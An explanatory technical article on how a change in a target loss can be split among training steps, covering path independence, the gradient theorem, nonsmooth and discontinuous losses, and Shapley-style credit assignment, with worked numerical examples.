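# Splitting a change in target loss over training steps: path independence, credit and estimation error

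## What does it mean to account for a change in target loss step by step?

A step-by-step account of a training run divides the total change in some loss over the run among the individual steps. The loss need not be the one that training reduces. People often train a model on a quantity that is easy to compute and hope that the quantity they care about improves along with it. Sometimes it doesn't, or it improves for a while and then gets worse, and they want to know when in the run that happened and what caused it.

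### Parameters, losses and steps

A model such as a neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and θ denotes the full list of them. A loss is a function of θ whose value is a single number measuring how badly the model does at some task, so lower is better. The gradient of a loss, written with the symbol ∇, is a list as long as θ. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as one parameter increases and the others stay fixed.

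In gradient descent, the simplest training method, each training step computes the gradient at the current θ, multiplies it by a small positive number (the learning rate) and subtracts the result from θ. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Most optimisers used in practice estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples, and many also mix in gradients from earlier steps, a technique called momentum.

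A run of N steps visits an ordered list of parameter vectors θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_N, called the trajectory. Each step changes the parameters by δₜ = θₜ₊₁ − θₜ, called its displacement. For large models, hardly anyone has the whole trajectory. They have only checkpoints, which are saved copies of the parameters, usually many steps apart. The public release of Pythia-1.4B, the language model used in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), has 154 checkpoints from a single run: one at step 0, one at each power of two from 1 to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence saves its open models at least every 1,000 steps, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), and has published 267 checkpoints for one of them. There may be a thousand displacements between two neighbouring checkpoints, and the checkpoints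 give only their sum. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) therefore uses a common kind of approximation, treating every training example in such an interval as if the model had met it at the earlier checkpoint.

### Proxy loss and target loss

The proxy loss P(θ) is the scalar that training reduces, and the target loss T(θ) is the scalar that someone cares about. Both are functions of the same parameters, so every training step changes both, even if no one measures T.

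*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), an operations research tutorial, gives an example with two roads. One road always costs 1, and the other costs Y, which varies with a feature x such as the weather. A model predicts Y from x, and a traveller takes the road with the lower predicted cost. The usual proxy is squared prediction error, but the traveller cares about the decision loss, which is the true cost of the road taken minus the true cost of the better road.

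These two losses can rank predictions in opposite orders. Suppose the model predicts Y = 5 and the true value is 2. The squared error is 9, but the traveller rightly takes the fixed road, so the decision loss is 0. If the model instead predicts 1.1 and the true value is 0.6, the squared error is 0.25, but the traveller wrongly takes the fixed road and the decision loss is 0.4. In Liu's own illustration, the straight line that fits the data much better puts the switch between roads at x = 4, although the right place is near x = 1. A line with a visibly worse fit puts the switch in the right place.

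A proxy is usually of some use. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) points out that when costs enter the decision linearly, lowering mean squared error can be consistent with lowering the expected decision loss. Its method recovers the gradient of the decision loss from the gradient of the squared error by filtering out the components that don't affect the decision. A step on the proxy can therefore include some movement that matters for the target and some that doesn't, so it makes sense to separate them.

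### Two ways to write the total

The total change in target loss over a run is T(θ_N) − T(θ₀). Call the measured difference T(θₜ₊₁) − T(θₜ) the step change of step t. Then

T(θ_N) − T(θ₀) = [T(θ₁) − T(θ₀)] + [T(θ₂) − T(θ₁)] + … + [T(θ_N) − T(θ_N₋₁)].

This is a telescoping sum. Every intermediate value of T appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last values remain. The identity requires no calculus and holds for any optimiser. T doesn't have to be smooth, so the identity also holds for a decision loss that jumps when the traveller changes roads. Computing the terms requires evaluating T at every point of the trajectory. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) start from the same sum in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, which studies why learning rates that suit small networks often suit large ones too.

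What the telescoping sum can't do is look inside a step. It gives one number per step, and if the question is which parameters, or which part of the optimiser, produced that number, some finer instrument is necessary. That instrument is the gradient, and it leads to the other way of writing the total:

T(θ_N) − T(θ₀) = ∫ ∇T(θ)·dθ,

where the integral runs along the trajectory. This is a line integral. To compute one, cut the path into a great many tiny moves, multiply the gradient at each place by the move made there (in the sense explained below), and add up the results. Training moves in jumps and leaves no continuous path behind it, but one can join θ₀ to θ₁ to θ₂ and so on with straight segments. For a smooth T the integral over each segment then equals the step change of that step, so the two expressions agree step by step as well as in total. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual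 Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, wrote the loss change of a neural network in this form. The value of such an integral depends only on the endpoints when the field under the integral sign is a gradient, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Fundamental Theorem for Line Integrals* sets out; this is the property of path independence.

The dot product ∇T·δ multiplies the rate at which T rises with each parameter by the amount that parameter moved, then adds the results over all parameters. If T rises by 3 per unit of some parameter and the parameter moved by −0.01, that parameter contributes −0.03. A parameter contributes nothing if it didn't move or if T is flat in its direction. The dot product also equals the length of the gradient times the length of the displacement times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is negative when the step goes broadly downhill on T, positive when it goes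 broadly uphill, and zero when the step is at right angles to the gradient.

Auroux (2007), in *18.02 Multivariable Calculus*, gives an example in which parts of a path make positive, negative and zero contributions to the change in a function. The function is f = xy, with gradient (y, x). The path runs from the origin along the x-axis to (1, 0), then along the unit circle up to the diagonal, then straight back to the origin. On the axis the gradient is perpendicular to the path, so that piece contributes 0 even though it is one unit long. The arc contributes +½ and the return segment −½. The contributions must sum to 0 because the path ends where it began.

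For tiny moves the dot product gives the change in T almost exactly. Over a whole training step it is only an estimate, because the gradient changes along the way and ∇T(θₜ)·δₜ uses its value at the start. This estimate is the first-order term of the step, and the residual is the step change minus this term. When the optimiser is plain gradient descent on the proxy with learning rate η, the displacement is −η∇P, and the first-order term becomes −η ∇T·∇P. *GRACE* (2026), a paper on choosing training data for reasoning models, derives a formula of this kind and shows that its error shrinks with the square of η. A small enough proxy step therefore lowers the target if the angle between the two gradients is less than 90°, and raises it if the angle is greater.

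### A run of four steps

A model with one parameter, x, can illustrate all of this. The target loss is T = ½(x − 1)², which is lowest at x = 1, and the proxy loss is P = ½(x − 2)², which is lowest at x = 2. Gradient descent on P starts at x = 0 with learning rate 0.5. The gradient of P is x − 2, so each step moves x half the remaining distance to 2.

| Steps taken | Position x | Proxy loss P | Target loss T | Step change in T |
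|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | +0.125 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.03125 | 0.28125 | +0.1563 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.0078 | 0.3828 | +0.1016 |
| Whole run | | | | −0.1172 |

The proxy loss falls to a quarter of its previous value at every step, so someone who watched only the proxy would see no sign of trouble. The target loss reaches its minimum after the first step and then rises over the other three, even though the optimiser hasn't changed. The product of the two gradients is (x − 1)(x − 2), which is positive below x = 1 and negative between 1 and 2. Increasing x therefore lowers both losses until x = 1, then lowers the proxy loss but raises the target loss between 1 and 2.

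The steps here are deliberately long, which makes the first-order terms inaccurate. At x = 0 the gradient of T is −1 and the displacement is 1, so the first-order term is −1, twice the true change of −0.5. At x = 1 the gradient of T is zero, so the first-order term of the next step is also zero, but T rises by 0.125.

If a single jump from 0 to 1.875 replaces the whole run, the target loss still goes from 0.5 to 0.3828, so the total change is again −0.1172. The line integral of x − 1 from 0 to 1.875 gives the same figure.

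### What the shares are for

A split assigns a number, called credit, to a step, a parameter, a training example or a part of the optimiser. Negative credit means that the loss fell. A split is complete if its credits add up exactly to the total change. The step changes in the table form a complete split by construction. The first-order terms generally do not, so an account built from them must list the residual separately.

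People often use such an account to find when the target loss T stopped falling and started to rise. In the four-step run this happened after the first step, and anyone who knew that would have stopped training there. People may also suspect that the harm built up over several steps, with no single step doing much. This was true here, since each of the last three steps raised T by far less than the first step had lowered it, but together they undid a little over three quarters of that reduction.

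Others want to know which part of the training was responsible. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, objected that training is usually viewed as one scalar going down over time, and divided the change in loss among individual parameters to see which helped and which hurt. Zenke and colleagues also gave credit to parameters, so that they could hold the important ones in place while the network learned its next task. Ghosh and colleagues instead singled out the directions of movement that changed the loss most. In transformers of different widths, the top 60 directions in each layer contributed nearly the same amount at every width and made up most of the fall in loss. The benefit of a wider network came mostly from the remaining directions.

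Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, studied a case closer to the proxy and target problem. They taught small language models to classify the sentiment of a text, then trained them to sort news by topic, and tracked the loss on the old task through 128 updates on the new one. The new task's loss is the proxy and the old task's loss is the target. They split each update's displacement into a part carried over from earlier gradients and a part due to the current gradient, and took the dot product of each part with the old task's gradient. They paid particular attention to the component of the old loss that grows as the model stops giving any of the old answers. In one run, the carried-over part had a summed credit of +11.183 nats (the unit of a loss in natural logarithms) and the current gradient had −2.709, against a measured rise of 10.536, which leaves a residual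 of about 2.06. The carried-over gradients appear to be responsible for the rise. Their credit was positive, and the current gradient's negative, in all 13 runs analysed this way.

It is not obvious how much the change in target loss at a step shows about what that step did for the final model. In the four-step run, the total of −0.1172 is compatible with any number of histories. A run that moved slowly from 0 to 0.125 and stopped would have the same total without coming near the best value of T. A run that went from 0 to 3 and then back to 1.875 would end in the same place as the original, but with step changes of +1.5 and −1.6172. Its last step would get more than three times the credit of any step in the table, nearly all of it for repairing damage done one step earlier. The single jump has no step from 0 to 1 to credit. Since the total is the same for every route between the same endpoints,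 the −0.5 assigned to the first step depends on the route and on how someone chose to divide it into steps.

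## Why does the total not depend on the path, and when does that fail?

The total change in target loss depends only on the parameters at the two ends of a run, because the sum of the changes at each step telescopes. This requires only that T be a function of θ, so that the same parameters always give the same loss, however training reached them. The line integral ∫∇T·dθ also requires that the gradient of T account for every change in its value. Losses with sharp corners meet this requirement in nearly all cases of interest, but losses that jump do not. If the target changes during training, or the loss depends on something outside θ, the parameters at the two ends no longer determine the total.

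### The gradient theorem

Let θ(s) be a smooth path that starts at a when s = 0 and ends at b when s = 1. T has one value at each point of the path, so T(θ(s)) is an ordinary function of the single number s. The chain rule gives its slope:

d/ds T(θ(s)) = (∂T/∂θ₁)(dθ₁/ds) + (∂T/∂θ₂)(dθ₂/ds) + … = ∇T(θ(s))·dθ/ds.

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The right side becomes the line integral, by definition. The left side is the integral of a slope, which the fundamental theorem of calculus equates with the difference between the end values. Hence

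∫ ∇T·dθ = T(b) − T(a).

This is the gradient theorem. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the shape of the path or the speed of travel. A path of straight segments, like the one joining the points of a training run, has corners where dθ/ds doesn't exist, but the theorem applies to each segment separately.

If b = a, the right side is zero, so a run that returns to exactly the parameters it started from has a total of zero, whatever path it took. This closed-loop result is equivalent to path independence, since going out along one path and back along another makes a loop. Conversely, if the integral of a continuous field around every loop is zero, the field must be the gradient of some function, and one can construct that function by integrating from a fixed starting point to each other point. A single loop with a nonzero integral proves that a field is not a gradient.

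A sum of gradient terms at separate points only approximates this integral. A closure check compares that sum with the directly measured T(b) − T(a). If the two disagree, the points may be too far apart, or the theorem may not apply to this T. More checkpoints help only with the first problem.

### Losses with kinks

Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: relu(t) = max(0, t). Its slope is 0 for t < 0 and 1 for t > 0, so it has a kink at t = 0, where it has no derivative. The proof above used the derivative of the loss at every point of the path, but the loss of a network with ReLUs has similar kinks along many surfaces in parameter space.

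A common reassurance is that the kinks take up no volume, so a θ chosen at random almost never lies on one. This isn't enough, because a path takes up no volume either and could run along a kink for its whole length. The computation inside a network can also hit kinks more often than the volume argument suggests. In *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, Bolte and Pauwels (2019) drew the weights of small ReLU networks uniformly between −1 and 1 and estimated how often some unit had to compute relu(0). For some architectures the probability was clearly above zero. (These networks had no constant terms, so once every unit in a layer outputs zero, every unit in the next receives exactly zero.)

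The example T(x, y) = |x|, which has a kink along the line x = 0, shows why the integral still gives the correct total. If a path crosses the line, it is on the line only for an instant, which adds nothing to the integral. If a path runs along the line, the slope in the x direction is ambiguous and could be anything from −1 to 1, but the path doesn't move in that direction, so the dot product multiplies the slope by zero.

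Bolte and Pauwels made this into a definition. A conservative field assigns each θ one or more candidate gradients, such that the integral around every closed loop is zero no matter which candidates one picks along the way. Equivalently, at almost every moment on any reasonable path, the slope of T equals v·dθ/ds for every candidate v. A function with such a field is called path differentiable and is path independent by construction. They proved that backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a network, produces members of a conservative field if the network's components are "tame", a condition that excludes endless oscillation and fractal detail. For such networks, integrating the output of backpropagation along a straight segment gives exactly the change in loss between its ends.

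Their proof extends an argument from *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2018), which established the chain rule for functions that change at a bounded rate and whose graphs divide into smooth pieces that fit together in a regular way. Tame functions have graphs of this kind, and they include most functions used in deep learning. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual components and the mathematics needed to define each one. ReLU, squared error and the hinge loss need only polynomials and inequalities. The hyperbolic tangent and cross-entropy also need exponentials, and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, needs a still larger class. Sums and compositions of functions in a tame class are also in that class. *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative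 fields* (Traoré, 2026) proves the chain rule without requiring the pieces to fit together regularly. It is enough that the loss is continuous and agrees at each point with one of finitely many smooth functions, even if the regions where each applies have very irregular boundaries.

Automatic differentiation can give different slopes for two formulas that define the same function. For example, relu(−t) + t equals relu(t) for every t, but when Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, differentiated both in the software library TensorFlow, they got a slope of 1 at t = 0 for the longer formula and 0 for the shorter. The difference between the two formulas is zero for every t, yet its computed slope at t = 0 is 1. This doesn't change an integral, since a single point has no length, but a first-order term computed at exactly that point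 would be wrong.

In *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) bounded how common such points are. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, and any finite set has zero volume, so showing that these points have zero volume doesn't show that they are rare. For networks in which every unit has its own bias, they proved that automatic differentiation gives the true derivative wherever one exists. They also proved that, for a given input, the fraction of representable parameter settings without a derivative is at most n/|M|, where n is the total number of kinks in all the units and |M| is the number of representable values. With a million ReLUs and 32-bit numbers, this is about 0.02%. With 16-bit numbers there are only 65,536 values, so the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. The bound also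 counts all settings equally, but training may favour special ones, such as those with biases that start at exactly zero.

The integral fails for some functions, even some that change at a bounded rate. *Pathological subgradient dynamics* (Daniilidis and Drusvyatskiy, 2019) uses a set A of real numbers such that every interval contains a positive length of both A and its complement. Let g(y) rise with slope 1 on A and fall with slope 1 elsewhere, and let Φ = xy + M·g(y) for some large constant M. The standard rule for nonsmooth functions admits all limits of nearby gradients and their averages. Slopes of both signs occur arbitrarily close to every y, so the rule allows any candidate gradient (y, x + h) with h between −M and M. Choosing h = −2x gives (y, −x), and a point that always moves against this candidate travels in a circle.

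Every small move on the circle appears to lower Φ, and the integral over one lap at radius r is −2πr². But the lap ends where it began, so the true change in Φ is zero. In another of their examples, the function rises steadily along a path that always moves against a candidate gradient. Bolte and Pauwels note that, in a precise mathematical sense, most functions of bounded slope are not path differentiable, although most functions that arise in applications are. So kinks in a continuous loss on a standard network are not a reason to doubt the gradient theorem.

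### Losses that jump

Many losses that people care about depend on a decision and are not continuous. Suppose treatment is right for a patient, and the doctor treats the patient if a model's output θ is at least 0.5. The risk R is 1 when θ is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Training moves θ from 0 to 1.

The slope of R is zero everywhere except at θ = 0.5, where it is undefined. The integral of the gradient is therefore 0, while the true change is R(1) − R(0) = −1. The residual is the whole change, and adding checkpoints doesn't reduce it because every measured gradient is zero. The theory of conservative fields doesn't help, since it covers only continuous functions. Continuity alone wouldn't guarantee that the integral equals the change, because the Cantor function rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere.

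Accuracy on a test set has the same defect. With n examples, accuracy changes only when the model's answer to an example flips between right and wrong, by 1/n for each flip, and its gradient is zero everywhere else. The traveller's decision loss in the two-road example also has this defect.

The simplest remedy is to evaluate R before and after each step and take the difference. This assigns −1 to the step that crosses 0.5 and 0 to all others, and the differences telescope to the correct total. If the step is long, one can locate the jump more precisely by evaluating R halfway along the step, keeping the half that contains the jump, and repeating. Ten rounds locate it to within about a thousandth of the step, though several jumps in one step take more searching. For a loss that is smooth between isolated jumps, the total is the integral of the gradient over the smooth parts plus the sum of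 the jumps. But the gradient can't divide a jump among the parameters.

Smoothing replaces R with a function that has a useful gradient, such as S(θ) = 1/(1 + exp((θ − 0.5)/τ)), where τ sets the width of the transition. The integral then gives the change in S rather than the change in R.

| Width τ | Change in S from θ = 0 to θ = 1 | First-order term of a single step from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.9999 | −0.0009 |
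| 0.5 | −0.462 | −0.393 |

With a narrow transition, the total is almost right, but nearly all of the slope lies in a thin band that a training step can skip. A wide transition makes the gradient informative from far away, but the total then covers less than half of the change in the loss that matters. Neither width is best in general, and anyone who smooths the target should compare the change in S with the change in R.

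Averaging over many cases can also smooth a target. If the right thresholds for different patients are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average risk at θ is 1 − θ, its slope is −1, and the integral gives the correct total of −1. However, software that differentiates the risk of each patient in a sample and then averages the slopes still gets zero, because each slope is zero.

### Targets that move during training

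Sometimes the target loss is different at different times in the run, so that it is a function T(θ, t) of the parameters and the time. The chain rule then has an extra term:

T(θ(t₁), t₁) − T(θ(t₀), t₀) = ∫ ∇T·dθ + ∫ (∂T/∂t) dt.

The first integral gives the change in loss due to the parameters moving, and the second gives the change due to the target moving. Because the target moves, a run can return to its starting parameters and still have a nonzero total.

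For separate training steps, write Tₜ for the target at step t. The corresponding identity is

Tₜ₊₁(θₜ₊₁) − Tₜ(θₜ) = [Tₜ(θₜ₊₁) − Tₜ(θₜ)] + [Tₜ₊₁(θₜ₊₁) − Tₜ(θₜ₊₁)].

The first bracket evaluates the new parameters on the old target, and the second changes the target while the parameters stay fixed. The order affects how the total is split between the two. Suppose the loss is ½(x − c)², and the parameter x and the target's position c both move from 0 to 1, so that the loss is zero at the start and at the end. If x moves first, its movement raises the loss by ½ and the movement of c lowers it by ½. If c moves first, its movement raises the loss by ½ and the movement of x lowers it by ½. If they move together, both contributions are zero. The total is zero in all three cases, but whether the parameter's movement counts as harmful or helpful depends on an arbitrary convention about the order.

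Some targets seem to change during training but are fixed functions of θ. One example is the average loss on text that the current model writes. The text changes throughout training, but the probability of each text depends only on θ, so the average does too. The gradient theorem therefore applies, provided that the integral uses the full gradient. Suppose a model with two parameters, x and y, writes a wrong answer with probability x and states it with confidence y. The loss is y for a wrong answer and zero for a right one, so the average loss is T = xy and ∇T = (y, x). A program that treats the sampled text as given omits the effect of x on how often wrong answers occur. It returns (0, x), whose integral depends on the path.

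A replay buffer, which is a store of examples that earlier versions of the model produced, makes the target depend on history. Two runs can reach the same θ with different buffers, and therefore with different losses. The same is true if the score comes from a judge, a second model that grades the outputs, and someone retrains the judge during the run. Scoring every checkpoint with the same frozen buffer or judge makes the target a function of θ again. One can also treat the judge's parameters φ as part of the state. The total change in T(θ, φ) then depends only on where both sets of parameters started and finished, and the split includes a separate term for changes in the judge.

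### State outside the parameters

A loss can also depend on numbers that the model stores but gradient steps don't adjust, such as the running averages in batch normalisation. During training, a batch-normalisation layer rescales its inputs using the mean and variance of the current batch. It also keeps running averages of those statistics, which the model uses at evaluation time. The evaluation loss is therefore a function of both θ and the running averages.

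A toy layer illustrates the effect. It receives the value θ on every example and outputs θ − m, where m is a running mean that moves a tenth of the way towards θ at each step. The target loss is ½(θ − m)². Both θ and m start at 0, and the first step moves θ to 1. After that step's update, m is 0.1 and the loss is 0.405. If θ stays at 1 for another 20 steps, m rises to 0.89 and the loss falls to about 0.006. Every first-order term for those 20 steps is zero because θ doesn't move, even though nearly all of the loss disappears.

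One fix is to treat the running averages m as additional variables and include the terms (∂T/∂m)·Δm in the sum. Another is to recompute the statistics from the same data at every checkpoint, which makes them functions of θ. For the same reason, random components such as dropout, which switches off units at random, need a fixed random seed or an average over many draws. The gradient history stored by the optimiser needs no such fix, because it affects the next step but not the loss at a given θ.

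### Quantities that do depend on the path

Many natural summaries of a run depend on the path even when T is a smooth, fixed function of θ. The table shows this for T = xy, using four routes from (0, 0), where T = 0, to (1, 1), where T = 1.

| Route | Total change in T | Share of x, ∫y dx | Share of y, ∫x dy | ∫(2y dx + x dy) | Length | Rises plus falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along x, then along y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
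| Along y, then along x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Straight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Straight to (2, 2) and back | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.24 | 7 |

Path length depends on the route, and theory limits it only weakly. Bolte and Pauwels proved that a continuous descent path on a tame loss has finite length if it stays in a bounded region. The sum of the absolute changes in loss also depends on the route, because rises and falls don't cancel. In the four-step run this sum is about 0.88, but a single jump between the same endpoints would give only 0.1172.

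The column ∫(2y dx + x dy) is the integral of a preconditioned gradient, in which each coordinate of ∇T has its own multiplier (here 2 for x and 1 for y). Optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients coordinate by coordinate when they choose a step. This changes the path, but ∇T·dθ still adds up to the change in T along it. Path independence is lost if the rescaled gradient replaces ∇T in the integral. With Adam, the multipliers also depend on past gradients, so the rescaled gradient isn't a function of θ alone.

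To see why the shares of x and y vary while their sum does not, consider a general expression A dx + B dy, where A and B are functions of x and y. Integrate it anticlockwise around a tiny rectangle of width h and height k. The upward trip on the right side and the downward trip on the left nearly cancel, and leave about (∂B/∂x)hk. The trips along the bottom and the top leave about −(∂A/∂y)hk. The loop integral can vanish for every small rectangle only if

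∂A/∂y = ∂B/∂x.

An expression that comes from a single function T in this way, with A = ∂T/∂x and B = ∂T/∂y, is an exact differential. It passes the test because both sides equal the mixed second derivative of T, which is the same in either order of differentiation. On a region without holes, any expression that passes the test is exact. A hole can break this. The field (−y, x)/(x² + y²) passes the test everywhere except the origin, where it is undefined, but its integral around the unit circle is 2π, and an exact differential would give 0.

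For the share of x alone, A is still ∂T/∂x but B is zero, so the test becomes ∂²T/∂y∂x = 0. When T = xy, the mixed derivative is 1, so the shares of x and y are both inexact differentials. Their integrals around any loop are equal and opposite, so their sum is exact. Similarly, in thermodynamics, heat and work each depend on how a process runs, but together they give the change in internal energy, which doesn't.

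The share ∫(∂T/∂θᵢ)dθᵢ is path-independent only if ∂²T/∂θⱼ∂θᵢ is zero for every other parameter θⱼ throughout the region, which means that T is the sum of a function of θᵢ alone and a function of the other parameters. Neural networks do not have this form, because the weights of successive layers multiply each other. The credits that Zenke and colleagues and Lan and colleagues gave to individual parameters therefore depend on the path as well as its endpoints. A parameter can get positive credit in one run and negative credit in another, even if both runs start and end at the same parameter values.

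## Why is there no single correct way to assign credit?

A completed training run has a fixed order of steps, so the change in target loss at each step is a definite number. Treating that number as the step's credit is a choice. Other rules divide the same total differently, and arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer one rule over another.

If we add a number to each credit in a complete split of N steps, and the added numbers sum to zero, we get another complete split. Every complete split can be reached this way from any other. We can choose N − 1 of the added numbers freely, and they determine the last, so the complete splits form a family with N − 1 dimensions. In the four-step run, adding 10 to the first credit and subtracting 10 from the second gives +9.5, −9.875, +0.1563 and +0.1016, which add up to −0.1172, as the step changes do. A closure check can catch errors in estimating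 the shares, but it can't tell us which complete split to use because they all pass.

### Two moves in either order

Even reasonable rules for splitting the change disagree. For example, let T = ½(x + y − 1)², starting at (0, 0), where T = 0.5. One move raises x by 1 and another raises y by 0.5. Together they bring T to 0.125, a change of −0.375.

If x moves first, T falls to 0, so x gets −0.5. The move in y then overshoots and raises T to 0.125, so y gets +0.125. If y moves first, T falls to 0.125, so y gets −0.375. The move in x then takes x + y from 0.5 to 1.5, which is equally far from 1, so T doesn't change and x gets 0. Depending on the order, x gets credit for more than the whole improvement or for none of it.

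Expanding the square shows where the disagreement comes from. The total change is

(½x² − x) + (½y² − y) + xy = −0.5 − 0.375 + 0.5.

The first two terms are the changes that each move would make alone. The third is an interaction, which appears only when both moves happen. Measuring the moves in order credits the whole interaction to whichever move comes second.

The Shapley value averages each move's credit over all possible orders. Here x gets −0.25 and y gets −0.125, since each move is second in one of the two orders and so gets half the interaction. The Aumann–Shapley method makes both moves gradually and at the same time, along the straight line x = s, y = 0.5s. The slope of T in either coordinate is 1.5s − 1, which averages −0.25 over the line. Multiplying by the distances moved gives −0.25 for x and −0.125 for y, the same as before. This time the interaction splits in half because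 the integral of y dx along the line is 0.25, half of 0.5.

Both constructions extend to a run of any length. Let sₜ be the fraction of step t applied so far, and define

G(s₀, s₁, …) = T(θ₀ + s₀δ₀ + s₁δ₁ + …).

The possible fractions form a cube with one dimension per step. The recorded run travels along the cube's edges, finishing each step before starting the next. The Shapley value averages over all the edge routes, one for each order of the steps. Aumann–Shapley follows the diagonal of the cube, which corresponds to the straight line from θ₀ to θ_N in parameter space, and gives step t the credit

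∫₀¹ ∇T(θ₀ + s(θ_N − θ₀))·δₜ ds.

In the four-step run, with the displacements held fixed, the results are as follows.

| Step | Displacement | Credit in recorded order | Credit in reverse order | Average over all 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.375 | −0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.125 | −0.1875 | −0.0313 |
| 3 | 0.25 | +0.1563 | −0.1875 | −0.0156 |
| 4 | 0.125 | +0.1016 | −0.1172 | −0.0078 |
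| Total | 1.875 | −0.1172 | −0.1172 | −0.1172 |

Reversing the order of the steps changes the sign of every step's credit. The average gives every step negative credit in proportion to its displacement, and Aumann–Shapley gives the same figures. In the recorded order, the target loss began to rise after the first step, but the last column doesn't show this.

### The same problem in economics

The same problem arises in economics when a change in spending is split between price and quantity. Suppose a price rises from 2 to 3 while the quantity sold rises from 10 to 12, so that spending rises by 16, from 20 to 36. If the price changes first, 10 of the increase is attributed to the price and 6 to the quantity, but if the quantity changes first, the split is 12 and 4. De Boer and Rodrigues (2019), in *Decomposition analysis*, trace these two price figures to the nineteenth-century formulas of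 Laspeyres and Paasche. They also describe the average of the two splits, 11 and 5 here, which Bennet proposed in 1920. For two factors, Bennet's average is the Shapley value, which Shapley published in 1953.

Structural decomposition likewise splits growth among several determinants. Dietzenbacher and Los (1998), in *Structural Decomposition Techniques*, computed 24 equivalent forms of one decomposition for the Netherlands between 1986 and 1992, one for each order in which four determinants can change. The four steps in the table can also change in 24 orders. The results varied a great deal between forms, although each form accounted for the same growth.

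They also found that the average of two of the forms, called polar, was very close to the average of all 24. One polar form changes the determinants from first to last, and the other changes them from last to first. If all interactions are between pairs, averaging an order with its reverse gives each member of a pair half of their interaction. In the table, step 1's values of −0.5 and +0.375 average to −0.0625, which is exactly its average over all orders. With interactions among three or more steps, the agreement is no longer exact, but averaging two orders still takes far less computation than averaging all of them.

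Another common method weights each determinant's change by the mid-point values of the others. It left almost no residual in the Dutch data, but Dietzenbacher and Los objected that it "only conceals the problem", since the 24 exact forms still gave different results. Likewise, in training, a tiny residual is evidence that the estimated shares are close to some complete split, but many other complete splits would also leave little or no residual.

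De Boer and Rodrigues advise choosing a method by the properties it should have, and they provide a decision tree for doing so. Shapley similarly listed the desired properties, or axioms, and worked out which rules satisfy them.

### Four axioms

The four usual axioms, stated here for moves in parameter space, are:

- Completeness: the credits add up to the total change in T.
- Symmetry: two moves get equal credit if swapping them never affects T.
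- Null player: a move gets zero credit if it never changes T, whichever other moves have happened. (In game theory, the participants who share a payoff are players.)
- Additivity: if T is the sum of two losses, each move's credit for T is the sum of its credits for the two.

Additivity matters when T is an average over test examples, because it lets one compute credits for each example and then average them. The next table applies several rules to the two-move example. The rule in the fourth row takes the effect of each move alone and multiplies both by the same factor so that they add up to −0.375.

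| Rule | Credit of x | Credit of y | Complete | Symmetric | Null player | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x first, then y | −0.5 | +0.125 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| y first, then x | 0 | −0.375 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Each move alone | −0.5 | −0.375 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Each move alone, rescaled | −0.214 | −0.161 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Half the total each | −0.1875 | −0.1875 | yes | yes | no | yes |
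| Shapley | −0.25 | −0.125 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Aumann–Shapley | −0.25 | −0.125 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four axioms. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves this by breaking the problem into simple pieces. For moves, the total is a sum of terms, one for each group of moves, and each term counts only when every move in the group has happened. In the example, the terms are −0.5 for x, −0.375 for y and +0.5 for the pair. Moves outside a group get nothing from its term, by the null player axiom. Moves inside it get equal amounts by symmetry, and those amounts add up to the term by completeness. By additivity, a move's credit is the sum of what it gets from each term, so each move gets its solo effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in.

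The theorem covers only rules that use the value of T when each move has happened completely or not at all. Aumann–Shapley, in the last row of the table, also uses the values in between, so it can differ from the Shapley value even though it satisfies the axioms.

The Shapley value and the Aumann–Shapley method can split the same change very differently. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, consider the function x¹⁰⁰y as x and y both go from 0 to 2. The Shapley value splits the change equally, because the function stays at 0 unless both variables change. Aumann–Shapley gives 100/101 of it to x and 1/101 to y, in proportion to their powers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the equal split naive, but it is less naive if the question is whether each variable's change was necessary, since both were.

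### The dispute over uniqueness

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued that integrated gradients stands out among methods for dividing a network's output among its inputs, such as the pixels of an image, relative to a neutral baseline such as a black image. The mathematics is the same as for dividing a change in loss among parameters, with θ₀ as the baseline, θ_N as the input and T in place of the network's output. Integrated gradients is the same method as Aumann–Shapley.

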